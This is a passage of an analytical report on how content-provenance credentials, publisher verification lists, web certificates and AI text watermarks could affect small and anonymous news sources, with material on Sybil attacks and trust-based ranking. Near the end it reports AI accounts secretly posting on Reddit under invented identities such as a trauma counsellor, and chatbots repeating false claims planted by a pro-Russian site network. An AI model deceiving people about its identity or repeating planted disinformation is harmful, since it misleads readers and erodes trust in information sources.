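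Let's Encrypt replaced the paperwork with an automated test. Software on a local news site's server, for example, requests a certificate for the site's domain. Let's Encrypt sends back a random code, and the software places it at an agreed address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, the requester must control the site, so it issues the certificate. Certificates lasted 90 days in the original design, and the software renews them automatically.

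| | Late 2015 | June 2017 | February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded over HTTPS worldwide (Firefox data) | about 40% | 58% | 81% |
| Websites using Let's Encrypt | almost none | 46 million | 192 million |
| Let's Encrypt's yearly budget | – | $2.61 million | $3.35 million |

In 2020 that came to less than two cents a site.

The first row has the same weakness as Google's 99% of installs, because page loads mostly measure big sites. The second row is better evidence about small sites, and so is *No domain left behind* (2017), in which Maarten Aertsen and colleagues studied the certificates that Let's Encrypt issued in its first year. They found that Let's Encrypt was succeeding at the cheap end of the hosting market, where small sites are. Many owners got HTTPS without having to ask for it. In April 2016, for example, the blogging service WordPress.com used Let's Encrypt to switch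 it on for more than a million domains that it hosted.

Free certificates were one of several causes. Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 had made encryption a priority, and browser makers were reserving new features for encrypted sites. In January 2017 Google's Chrome browser also started marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages.

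Chrome began warning users about sites without certificates only after any site could get one for free. If Chrome had done this in 2014, a small site would have had to pay or look dangerous. The blogging pioneer Dave Winer objected that the warning would still fall on old sites that nobody maintains, though nothing was wrong with them. An archive of a local paper that closed in 2009 has nobody to install even a free certificate, and it won't have anybody to sign its photographs either.

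### The company name in the address bar

Certificate authorities also sold a more expensive certificate, called extended validation (EV), which required them to check that the buyer was a legally registered organisation. Browsers showed the organisation's name beside the web address, often in green. A bank might pay several hundred dollars a year for one. EV is the closest the web has come to a publisher's identity assertion with a prominent label.

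In September 2019 Chrome moved the site owner's name from the address bar to a panel that people must click to see. Firefox did the same the next month, and Apple's Safari had already dropped the name in 2018. Google's researchers had tested the change by removing the name for some Chrome users, and most measures of behaviour didn't change, according to *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), by Christopher Thompson and colleagues. If people had relied on the name, more of them should have hesitated on pages without it. In surveys, the team also tried 14 variations on how browsers present a site's identity, and none significantly improved people's understanding.

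The names weren't reliable either. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", like the payments company, and got an EV certificate for it. This took less than an hour of his time and cost $177. The authority had made no mistake, because the company really was called that. A checked legal identity proved much less than the green letters suggested, and a fake news site could register a company with a respectable name just as easily. IPTC's list is harder to fool in this way, since IPTC looks at what the applicant publishes.

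This evidence suggests that readers will mostly ignore a publisher's verified name, as they largely ignored the "cr" logo in the experiment by Trattner and colleagues. But it doesn't cover ranking software, which would read the name every time. Banks that bought the more expensive EV certificates got a green label that few people used. Google never gave those certificates extra weight in search, so small sites lost no visibility by going without them. Google's representative John Mueller has told site owners that a free certificate counts the same as a paid one.

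### What a machine can check for nothing

The three app and web checks that still matter differ most in what they establish.

| Check | What it establishes | What a small producer needs | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's app review | The app meets Apple's guidelines | $99 a year and perhaps several attempts | No place in the App Store |
| Android verification | Who the developer is | An ID and a fee, or no more than 50 users' devices | A slow route for determined users |
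| Basic web certificate | Control of a domain | Free software | A browser warning and slightly lower rank |

Let's Encrypt can serve hundreds of millions of sites with a small staff because a program can check in seconds whether someone controls a domain. Programs cannot reliably determine whether an organisation is a genuine news publisher, so paid staff have to read each application.

Because certificates are issued automatically, a basic one means very little, and the fake flood site can get one as easily as the local site can. By the end of 2020, 84% of phishing sites used HTTPS, according to the security company PhishLabs. Many people still took the browser padlock as a sign that a site was honest. Only 11% of participants in a 2021 Google study correctly understood the icon, and Chrome replaced it in 2023. Since every site can get a certificate, rewarding certificates in search rankings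 wouldn't entrench anyone or push down a fake. If a search engine had added 0.15 for HTTPS, all three flood sites would have received it and their order would have stayed the same.

Access to certificates widened while issuing them became more concentrated. By 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined, according to *Let's Encrypt* (2019), by Josh Aas and colleagues, who built it. The danger of this concentration became clear in early 2020, when a bug in one of its checks affected about three million certificates. The rules required Let's Encrypt to cancel them within days. It cancelled about 1.7 million but left most of the rest in place for a while, because cancelling them would have broken working sites.

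This concentration has done much less harm to small sites than concentration did in credit ratings. Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit funded by sponsorship and donations, so it gains nothing from stricter requirements. Its method is an open standard that rival authorities also use, so a site can switch to one of them by changing a setting. Browser makers also discipline the authorities, in a way that no regulator disciplined Moody's or S&P. In 2018 Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's business, one of the largest authorities, after finding that it had issued some improperly for years.

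A trusted camera credential falls somewhere between the two kinds of check. Once a phone model has passed C2PA's conformance programme, anyone who owns that model can sign any number of pictures without asking permission, so for a local reporter it works much like a free web certificate. A developer who wants to write signing software for small newsrooms is treated more like an app developer. The certificate authority SSL.com offers free C2PA certificates, but the software must first pass the evaluation, and placing a random code on a server can't prove that software keeps its keys safe, as it can prove control of a website.

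## What a trusted credential costs small publishers and anonymous sources

The second premise of the entrenchment claim is that small and anonymous sources get credentials less often than the quality of their work warrants. Nobody has counted how many reliable small outlets hold credentials, so the best available evidence is what they must do to get one. SSL.com gives its free signing certificates to the makers of approved signing software, so the local flood site could get one only by making such software. It could instead use someone else's approved software and add its own name with an identity assertion.

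### Putting a newsroom's own software through the programme

SSL.com's guide, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, sets out the steps. The local site would send C2PA an expression of interest, sign a legal agreement, and demonstrate that its software writes manifests and handles certificates correctly. It would also have to write a security document explaining how the software creates and stores its private keys and stops other people from signing with them. If C2PA approves the software, it sends a letter. A certificate authority then checks that the organisation is registered and operating before issuing the certificate.

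According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants also supply diagrams and documentation and work through questions with the programme's staff. The work continues after approval because C2PA keeps revising the specification and its requirements. Shanley compares the process to product certification. His employer sells a service that spares customers this work, so he has a reason to stress its difficulty, but the list of requirements supports his account.

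IPTC went through the programme itself and now signs the pictures on its own blog. So an applicant doesn't have to be a large software company, although IPTC's experience writing technical standards probably helped.

In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, SSL.com's chief executive, Leo Grove, argues that stricter rules always add costs and that the organisations best able to absorb those costs aren't always the most innovative. His description of the problem is fair, though his company also sells a premium tier. But the certificate is the last step, and making it free doesn't reduce the work that comes before it.

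The offer does help a developer who writes signing software for small newsrooms, up to a point. A free certificate lasts a year and comes with up to 10,000 time stamps, which let people verify a signature after the certificate expires. If the developer serves 50 local sites and each publishes five pictures a day in four sizes, the software would sign 1,000 files a day and use up the free stamps in ten days.

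### Buying the software and adding a name

IPTC recommends that newsrooms buy approved software. A newsroom that does so pays from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year for the certificate for its identity assertion, depending on the certificate authority. Whichever route a newsroom takes, IPTC expects most of the cost to come from the work of adding signing to the newsroom's existing publishing process.

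The market for this software is small. In July 2026 IPTC listed seven approved products that newsrooms could connect to their own systems, and it knew of only one, from Trufo, with built-in support for IPTC's recommended approach.

In the earlier invented example, a credential brought the local site an extra $4,000 a year. Suppose the site avoids the cost of connecting its systems by uploading each picture to a signing service's web page. At ten pictures a day and two minutes each, this takes about 122 hours a year, or roughly $3,000 of a reporter's time at $25 an hour. The site comes out about $500 ahead if its certificate costs $500, but loses about $1,000 if the certificate costs $2,000. The signing service's fee would be extra and could wipe out the $500 gain.

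To be approved for IPTC's Verified News Publishers List, a publisher must give IPTC the name and address of a registered legal entity. Someone with authority over the organisation has to apply, and IPTC's credential policy requires documents proving that authority unless the organisation qualifies for a shorter process. Approval lasts a year. The publisher also needs a certificate from one of five authorities, which must check that the organisation is registered in a jurisdiction they support.

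The residents' blog would fail at the first question because it isn't a legal entity. An outlet that its government has refused to register would fail there too. Accurate reporting wouldn't help either of them, because IPTC doesn't judge accuracy.

Organic farmers can cut such costs by sharing a certificate, but small publishers can't do the same under IPTC's certificate policy. It excludes any certificate that a vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing it would verify all the vendor's customers as news publishers. The reason is sound, since a fake site could otherwise get onto the list by becoming a customer, but the policy also means that each local site needs its own certificate.

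When IPTC launched the list in 2024, the publishers with certificates were all large broadcasters: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and Germany's WDR. In December 2024, applications were not generally open. IPTC's policy was to choose among applicants partly by how easily it could prove their identity, which it noted might be easier for its own members. By July 2026 it was inviting news publishers to apply through its website, but the certificate policy it updated in November still describes the requirements as potentially restrictive, to keep numbers manageable during the early rollout.

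Starting with a few well-known organisations is a sensible way to run a pilot, and none of this shows that IPTC has turned small sites away. But the SEC's list of rating agencies also began with well-known firms, and a search engine that adopted IPTC's list today would be adopting it at the same early stage.

People who don't run a registered company can instead use an identity claims aggregator, an intermediary that checks a creator's accounts and websites. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts the working group behind the identity assertion, explains that certificates suit large newsrooms, while individuals are identified by their social media handles and personal websites. Although the standard accepts both, a ranking might not, because an aggregator can confirm that the person who runs a certain account posted the flood picture, but not that the person is a journalist.

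### Signing phones, and pictures that lose their signature

The easiest way for the local reporter to get a credential is to use a phone that signs the photos it takes, such as a recent Google Pixel, because she doesn't have to apply to anyone. A ranking that rewarded the phone's signature alone would exclude far fewer small sources than one that rewarded a publisher's name.

Professional cameras are less open. Canon's authenticity system is specifically for news organisations, according to IPTC. Kaye and Dixon found that one camera maker planned to offer C2PA functions only to selected media outlets, and those outlets would need a separate licence. A freelance photographer could own the same camera as a newspaper's staff and be unable to sign photos with it. Leica and Nikon have released cameras that use older versions of the standard, and credentials from these cameras may not appear in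 Google's search display, which requires version 2.1 or later.

People with old phones are the larger group. C2PA rates the exclusion of people who use older devices as "high" on all its scales, including severity and likelihood. Like its other ratings, this is a forecast from 2024, but the risk applies directly to the local reporter.

A signed picture may lose its credential before it reaches readers. A reporter might send it to her editor through a messaging app, and he might crop it in software that doesn't support the standard. The site's publishing system would then make several sizes, and a delivery network would compress them again. If each of these four steps preserved the credential 80% of the time, only 41% of signed pictures would reach readers with it.

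Publishers can set most delivery networks to keep the metadata, according to IPTC, but someone has to know about the setting, and every resized copy needs its own signature. Kaye and Dixon describe one large network that discards credentials whenever the customer has switched off its preservation setting. A newspaper has engineers who can handle this, but at a site with two reporters the task probably falls to whoever set up the website, who may no longer work there.

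Watermarks can help recover lost credentials from an online database, but IPTC notes that these databases can be expensive to maintain. It also notes that the watermarking systems it knows of are commercial, except for open ones such as Adobe's TrustMark, whose watermarks a determined person can easily remove.

All these hurdles exclude people without time, money or paperwork, so for a publisher's mark, the second premise is probably true of small sites now. The premise is weaker for a camera's mark, and should weaken further as signing phones become common, provided the software between the phone and the reader stops deleting the signature. Large outlets have hardly started signing either, so small and large outlets still differ more in their ability to sign than in how much they do.

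### Sources who can't give their names

Anonymous sources risk being identified, and money doesn't solve that problem. Suppose an employee of the company that runs the dam above the flooded town films a closed gate that should have been open. She would lose her job if her employer identified her.

An identity assertion works by connecting a picture to someone's existing reputation, and anonymity removes that connection. Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, says in IPTC's answers to publishers, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity."

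This is right about authorship but too strong about pictures. A phone's signature can show that a camera recorded the video and that nobody has altered it since, without naming the person who held the phone. Whether she stays anonymous depends on the certificate, because one she reuses works like a serial number. If the video of the gate carries the same certificate as a garden photo she posted under her own name, her employer can connect the two.

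IPTC recommends that a trusted publisher sign on the source's behalf. For example, an employee sends a video to a newspaper and proves to its reporters who she is. The newspaper strips the old credentials and signs the video itself. Readers know that the newspaper stands behind the video, and the employee's name never appears.

Newspapers have protected sources this way for centuries. An editor can check the video against other evidence, and the newspaper's name gives a stranger's clip credibility. But a provenance ranking makes the source depend on the publisher in a new way. Suppose the video would score 0.80 on her own anonymous page and 0.70 on the newspaper's page. A boost of 0.15 for a recognised publisher's signature raises the newspaper's score to 0.85, so its page outranks hers even though she supplied the video.

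She would therefore do better to take the video to the newspaper than to post it herself or give it to the local site, which can't offer the same service unless it has paid for a certificate and passed IPTC's approval. Good tips would go to publishers that already have credentials, and the exclusive stories would further strengthen their reputations. If no such publisher wanted the story, perhaps because the dam company was a big advertiser or the town was too small to matter, the video would stay at the bottom of the results.

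The arrangement also means that someone at the newspaper knows the source's name, so a court or a hostile government can pressure the newspaper to reveal it.

IPTC's advice also creates a problem for small sites. If the local reporter strips her phone's credential to protect someone, she removes the only one she got for free, and replacing it takes approved signing software. A site without that software has to choose between publishing whatever details the phone recorded and publishing an unsigned picture.

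Some supporters of certification treat anonymity itself as a warning sign. The Journalism Trust Initiative suggests that platforms could use its audits to boost verified media while cutting off traffic to "anonymous disinformation mills". A ranking that identified these mills only by their lack of a verified name would also penalise the dam employee's page.

### Whether identity stays optional

The human rights group WITNESS, which works with people who use video to document abuses, supports provenance technology and also studies how it could expose them. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026 and reviewed by around thirty experts, describes seven scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the switch to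 turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the video anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes the scenario at length. Despite the article's title, the danger in that scenario comes from signed metadata, not watermarks. Anthropic says its text watermark carries no identifying information and nobody can trace it to a person or a chat.

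WITNESS also worries that, while a single picture with a time and a rough location may be harmless, someone who collected an activist photographer's pictures over several months could map her movements. Checking a credential can also leave a record, which may expose readers. And a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry a verified credential. WITNESS points out that this would need no change to the C2PA standard, because it allows identity assertions that have legitimate uses elsewhere.

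These scenarios show what could go wrong but not how often. The World Privacy Forum's report reaches similar conclusions from C2PA's own documents. C2PA removed named people from its core standard in January 2024, which its drafters called a "philosophical change". The working group that writes the identity assertion started the next month. Kaye and Dixon note that identity remains contentious because some creators want their names on everything and others need theirs left off.

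C2PA (2024) answers that its system is open and opt-in. Nobody has to put sensitive information in a credential, and since version 2.0 the assertions that C2PA itself controls can't include explicit personal details. C2PA also advises software makers to let creators control what the software records and review it before signing. Creators can sign anonymously or under a pseudonym, and can redact some of the information afterwards.

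Each of these protections has limits. Software makers can ignore guidance. They now sign a legal agreement to join the conformance programme, but the evaluation SSL.com describes covers the specification and security, not what a program attaches by default. Kaye and Dixon also found that redaction is partial. Nobody can redact the record of actions, such as crops, and a redaction leaves a note that something was removed. A reader might learn that somebody removed a location, which is itself a clue. Copies of the original credential may also survive in an online database.

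Making identity optional is a good answer to the worry that people will have to reveal their names to use the system, but it doesn't solve the ranking problem. If a feed boosts signed posts, the dam employee can still leave her name off, but she loses readers by doing so. C2PA recognises this problem and advises platforms that downrank content to consider who has access to the tools and the position of people who sign anonymously. It also wants to warn large social media companies against requiring credentials before everyone can get them. C2PA and its critics mostly agree on this point, but C2PA doesn't control how feeds rank posts.

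### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Some cryptographic methods let people sign a picture without revealing their names. Paquin (2026) compares four of them in *Privacy for C2PA signers* and has built prototypes of two.

| Method | Can viewers link two pictures by the same signer? | Can the issuer recognise the certificate? | Does C2PA's current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate that the signer makes and reuses | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
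| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| A selective-disclosure signature | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof added after signing | No | No | Partly |

A self-signed certificate suits someone who wants a steady pseudonym, such as a resident who has criticised the town council for years under an invented name. Readers can confirm that all her pictures were signed with the same key, so she can build a record. But no authority has vouched for the key, so a ranking based only on the Trust List would give her no credit. Paquin has also proposed letting the owner of a website sign identity assertions in the website's name, so that readers would trust a picture as much as if they had found it on that site. This would cost small publishers little, since Let's Encrypt automates the check that someone controls a website.

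Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so the dam worker's employer couldn't connect her video to the garden picture. The authority that issued the certificates could still recognise each one.

With selective disclosure, an issuer such as a press agency signs a credential listing several facts about a photographer, including her name, role and employer. She can then produce a proof that reveals only her employer. A checking program can confirm that the agency signed the credential, but it can't tell which photographer used it or whether two proofs came from the same person. However, C2PA requires the whole manifest, including the identity assertion, to be signed with an ordinary certificate. Paquin explains that this signature is linkable and could undo the privacy of everything inside the manifest.

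A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, avoids this problem. The photographer signs the file as usual, and software then replaces the signature with a proof that nobody has changed the file, that the certificate was valid, and that a trusted authority issued it. The proof hides the certificate's serial number and key. Signing follows the current standard, but today's checking tools can't read the proof, so for now a platform would treat it as unrecognised.

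These methods hide a person in a group, so the protection depends on the group's size. If an agency has 500 photographers, a proof that one of them took the picture leaves 500 candidates, while the same proof from the local site leaves two. Even perfect cryptography would protect a large organisation's staff much better than a small one's.

A personhood credential would make the group far bigger. It would prove only that its holder is a real person with no other such credential from that issuer. Each website would see a pseudonym that stays the same across visits but differs from the ones the person uses on other sites. This would hinder Sybil attacks, because running a thousand accounts would take a thousand people. The dam employee could show that a real person holds the account without revealing who.

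A personhood credential wouldn't show that an anonymous source's video was real, since a real person can upload a generated video of a collapsed bridge. The issuer would also have to check that nobody signs up twice, perhaps with an identity document or an eye scan, so people who lack documents or fear the issuer could still be left out. A feed could reasonably use the credential to decide whose votes and follows to count, but it would be a poor reason to boost a video.

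### Who gets caught by marks on AI text

Small and anonymous sources avoid nearly all of these burdens if a ranking only demotes AI-marked content. The burden then falls on people who use AI for honest reasons, especially those who translate with it or write in a second language.

Techdirt founder Mike Masnick argues in the site's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that text watermarks most burden the people who benefit most from AI tools, such as non-native English speakers and some disabled people. He says that knowing "some AI was used on this" doesn't help a reader judge whether their work is honest. Masnick doesn't measure this burden, but the way watermarks work supports his argument.

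Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark also marks text the model has only proofread, which the law exempts. Anthropic says that light corrections leave little to detect. Both can be right, because whether the watermark is detectable depends on the length of the text.

In the simplified watermark described earlier, if Claude made r of every 100 free choices, the expected number of matches with the key is:

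matches = r + (100 − r) ÷ 2 = 50 + r/2

With 100 free choices and the earlier threshold of 65 matches, Claude would have to make about 30 of the choices for a detector to flag the text. The share of matches due to chance varies less in longer texts. With 1,000 free choices, an unmarked text very rarely has more than about 547 matches, so Claude would need to make only about 95 of the choices, fewer than one in ten. A second-language writer who asked Claude to smooth out a long article could easily reach that number, but a fluent writer who had it fix a few commas would not.

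A rule that ignores writers' language can still penalize mainly one group. Suppose a feed carries 1,000 honest articles, 200 of them by second-language writers. Those writers used AI heavily enough to trigger the watermark in 60% of their articles, and the other writers did so in 10% of theirs. Demoting watermarked articles would then penalize 120 by second-language writers and 80 by everyone else, so the group that wrote one fifth of the articles would receive 60% of the penalties. The real rates are unknown, but people who need more help with their English presumably use AI more heavily.

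Translation is the clearest case, because a translation by Claude carries the full watermark. The national newspaper can pay someone to translate its flood coverage into Polish, but the local site has to use Claude. If a search engine demoted watermarked text, Polish speakers in the town would find the newspaper's version above the local site's, which came from people who were there.

The reporter might not even know this had happened. In December 2026, four months after the EU's marking rule took effect, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that the big AI companies were still struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne he was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detector. Without one, a writer can't test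 her article before publishing it or show a platform that it made a mistake.

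## How much protection against synthetic manipulation it buys

The burden on small and anonymous sources might be worth accepting if provenance ranking kept enough manipulation away from readers. The best argument that it would concerns the number of fake sources more than fake pictures. A ranking that counts links, votes or followers works only if most of them come from different people, and one person with a language model can now run thousands of plausible sites and accounts. Getting a thousand names onto a vetted list of publishers is much harder. Economists and computer scientists worked out most of this argument about twenty years ago, for online forums and file-sharing networks.

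### One person with many names

Suppose the flooded town's residents set up a site where anyone can vote on which pictures are genuine. The owner of the fake site registers 500 accounts and uses them to vote for its picture of the collapsed bridge. This is a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows how the obvious defences fail when no central authority vouches for identities.

The voting site could give every account a puzzle that takes up most of a computer's power, so that nobody can solve two at once. But the oldest phone in town has to be able to solve it, so an attacker with 1,000 times that phone's computing power gets 1,000 votes. All the accounts also have to solve their puzzles at the same moment, or the attacker can solve them one after another and register as many accounts as they like.

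Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't fix this. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, an attacker with five accounts can admit any number of others. If members check newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one old phone can cheat by showing a different name to each group of five. With 100 honest members, the attacker can get 20 names admitted, each vouched for by five of them.

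The defences would hold only if everyone had nearly equal resources, everyone checked all the accounts at once, and each account needed more people to vouch for it than there were cheats in the whole system. Douceur argues that no large system can meet those conditions, so some authority has to vouch for identities. His less obvious examples of such an authority include a scheme that builds keys into a machine's hardware, which is roughly what the maker of a signing phone does.

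*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an authority stops Sybil attacks only if it gives each person exactly one identity, which C2PA's Trust List doesn't attempt. One Pixel phone can sign any number of pictures with a new certificate for each, so a ranking can't tell 500 witnesses from one person with 500 pictures. The feature that hides the dam employee from her employer would also hide the fake site's owner. IPTC's publisher list comes closer to the one-identity requirement, since every entry needs a registered organisation that IPTC has looked at.

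*A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that writers deposit money as a bond on their factual claims. Bigger bonds would bring more visibility, and a randomly drawn jury would settle challenges. If 200 of 1,000 potential jurors were colluding, then by the paper's formula their chance of controlling a 51-person jury would be no more than about one in 10,000. But if each of the 200 secretly ran five juror accounts, they would hold 1,000 of 1,800 places and control most juries. The scheme therefore requires every participant to have a verified identity. It would also favour publishers who can afford to lock up large bonds.

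### What newcomers have to pay

When new names are free to create, it is rational to distrust them. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much distrust is necessary. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. In every round, a fraction α of the players leave and are replaced by new ones.

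Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent, because everyone can refuse to cooperate next time with a player who has just cheated. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick's remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating from the start, even though established players sometimes cheat them. Changing names is then no longer worthwhile, because the cheat would have to go through this again.

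Where 1 stands for complete cooperation, the average payoff per round is then

V = 1 − α/(2 − α)

If 10% of players leave each round, V is about 0.95. A player who stays for the average ten rounds loses about half of one round's gains in total. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better, provided that turnover is below 30%, the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, players could do better by all threatening to stop cooperating for good after a single offence. With thousands of players, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so that threat would end all cooperation.

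This is a strong defence of treating new sites warily, but the model imposes only modest dues, once, on everybody. A search engine that held new sites back for their first few months would be following the same logic, but the model doesn't justify holding them back until they buy a certificate.

In the most efficient arrangement, established players also gain what newcomers lose. Making newcomers start small and build up slowly would waste more, because nobody gains from it. Newcomers who stay long enough later gain from those who join after them, but a news site that closes after a year never does.

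Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, but found that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can keep out poor players who would cooperate. Suppose a unit of money matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a rich one. Cheating brings in about 1 extra each time, so the fee has to be around 100 units before a rich cheat minds paying it again. Ten rounds of cooperation are worth only about 10 to a poor player, who therefore never joins. The same problem applies directly to certificates, with a government-funded propaganda operation in much the same position as the rich player and a two-reporter news site in that of the poor one. Friedman and Resnick prefer giving each person a single lifetime pseudonym in each community, an early form of the personhood credential.

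### A ranking has to start somewhere

A ranking is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links or votes and not on who anyone is. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that in any symmetric ranking, somebody can overtake a rival by adding fake identities. According to lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, this is true even if the attacker can add only one fake identity.

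Suppose, as an extreme case, that a search engine ranks the newspaper first because of the links pointing to it. The fake site's owner then copies the entire web, including every site and link. A symmetric ranking scores both webs identically, so the copy of the newspaper ranks as high as the real one.

The search engine could rank sites by how few clicks it takes to reach them from a trusted site, such as the county's emergency office. If the office links to the local site and the local site links to the newspaper, the local site is one click away and the newspaper is two. Even if the fake site has 10,000 sister sites, no path leads from the office to any of them. A site also can't push down one that ranks above it, because the shortest path to the higher site doesn't pass through the lower one. This kind of ranking, called PathRank, is fully proof against fake identities.

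The best-known practical version is TrustRank, which Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen described in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). People check a small set of sites by hand, and trust spreads from those sites along links, weakening at each step.

Suppose the emergency office has 100 points, and every site passes on 85% of its points, split equally among the sites it links to. If the office links to the local site and the newspaper, each gets 42.5. If the newspaper links to ten pages and one of them, by mistake, is the fake site, the fake site gets 3.6 points. The owner can raise that score to about 13 by adding a second site and having the two link only to each other, which keeps the points circulating. So TrustRank isn't completely immune to fake identities, but all the owner's sites together can never hold more than about 24 points, however many there are.

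The team tested TrustRank on an index of about 31 million sites, starting from only 178 trusted ones. They divided the ranked sites into 20 groups and found no spam in the top five groups. Under PageRank, Google's original method of ranking by links, almost a fifth of the second group was spam. However, the team only chose starting sites with a clearly identifiable organisation behind them, such as a government body, a university or a company, so the residents' blog would not have qualified, however accurate it was. It could still have earned trust through a link from a site that already had some, a much better chance than an eligibility filter would give it.

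*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) makes that difference precise. It measures a ranking's spam resistance as the cost of taking over existing sites divided by the share of the total score that the attacker gains. If the resistance is 0.5, capturing 10% of the score costs at least 5% of what it would cost to take over every untrusted site. The original PageRank has no resistance, because new sites are free and each one brings in some score. A ranking that scores only trusted sites can't be spammed, but it leaves out nearly everything, a kind of damage the paper calls distortion.

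They then proved that a version of PageRank used at Google, which restarts from trusted sites, keeps resistance high and distortion low if the links connect the web well enough. Distortion here means departure from the ranking that links alone would produce. The result means that provenance ranking can protect against manipulation without a filter. It is less helpful to newcomers, because links already favour famous sites, so a ranking with low distortion leaves incumbents roughly where they were.

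These results don't require everyone to start from the same place. Traupman explains that the impossibility result applies to symmetric systems, and a ranking that starts from the person searching isn't symmetric. A resident could start from the emergency office and the parish newsletter, and someone in Warsaw from a Polish broadcaster. The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* protects every group of honest users at the same time, including groups whose tastes conflict. A person who chose to start inside a network of fake sites would get fake sites. Most people would probably never choose, so the platform's default list would determine what they saw.

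A link identifies a website, but a picture reposted on a feed is separated from its original website, and anyone can put a newspaper's logo on it. If the newspaper's signed identity assertion stays with the picture, readers or software can extend their trust in the newspaper to the picture, and an impostor can't claim that trust. I think this is the strongest practical case for provenance ranking.

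### How much manipulation there is

Keeping up a convincing false persona used to take a person hours, which limited fake accounts much as Douceur's puzzles do. Language models have removed most of that limit.

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts, but the experiment still ran for months on a forum whose members enjoy scrutinizing arguments. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned of large groups of such accounts that coordinate and adapt on their own. Their warning is a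 forecast, so the Zurich accounts are better evidence of what is already possible.

News sites are also cheap to fake. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had found 49 largely AI-written news sites when it began counting in May 2023, and 1,271 two years later. Many exist to collect advertising money rather than to persuade, and the count doesn't show how many people read them.

Some operators may be writing for machines. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites with few visitors, publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the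 network. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly when there is little reliable coverage of a subject. The two teams chose their questions differently, so both results could be right. The models have also changed since then.

The volume of synthetic text on the web overstates the problem for search engines. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that about half of new English-language articles on the web were AI-generated, but that only 14% of the articles appearing in Google's results were. Its detector makes mistakes, and an AI-written article may be accurate. Still, ordinary ranking seems to keep out a lot of mass-produced text without using credentials, so a provenance signal should be credited only with the additional text it keeps out.

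Provenance ranking would add the least protection on subjects with few reliable sources, where planted content does best, because there may be no signed page to boost. Suppose only the local site and a fake site cover a small flood, and neither has a credential. Boosting signed pages would change nothing, and filtering out unsigned pages would remove both, leaving the reader with nothing about the flood.

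### Fakes without a mark

Cooperating AI companies mark their output, but people can run other models on their own computers. Young and colleagues at Microsoft expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no mark. They also expect skilled attackers, including governments and organised criminals, to be able to defeat every marking method. From 2027, a California law they describe would bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that don't mark their output. This might make such models harder to find, but it wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

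Platforms can look for unmarked fakes with detectors that judge a picture's appearance. Young and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators if nobody is trying to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse, and deliberate attacks have cut the share of deepfakes that some tools catch to below 30%. The Microsoft team also points out that a better detector does more damage when it misses a fake, because people trust it more.

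### Signed pictures that mislead

A signed picture can still carry a false caption, as with the archive photograph of the wrong flood. In a Google-led study of fact-checked images, Nicholas Dufour and colleagues found that genuine pictures in a false context were a leading form of visual misinformation. Their data end in late 2023, when generated images were quickly becoming more common, so the balance has probably shifted towards them, but reusing an old photograph is still the easiest way to mislead people with a picture.

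Even a signed record stating that a camera took a picture may be false. Young and colleagues found that a conventional offline camera or recorder can't produce high-confidence provenance, because its owner has physical control of it and may be able to interfere with the software that writes the record or use its key to sign false statements.

Phones may be easier to secure than cameras because their software can check whether someone has tampered with it and report the result, though expensive cameras may have a protected chip. A photo from a local reporter's new phone could therefore count as better evidence than one from a newspaper's older camera, if the ranking took account of the assurance level in the certificate.

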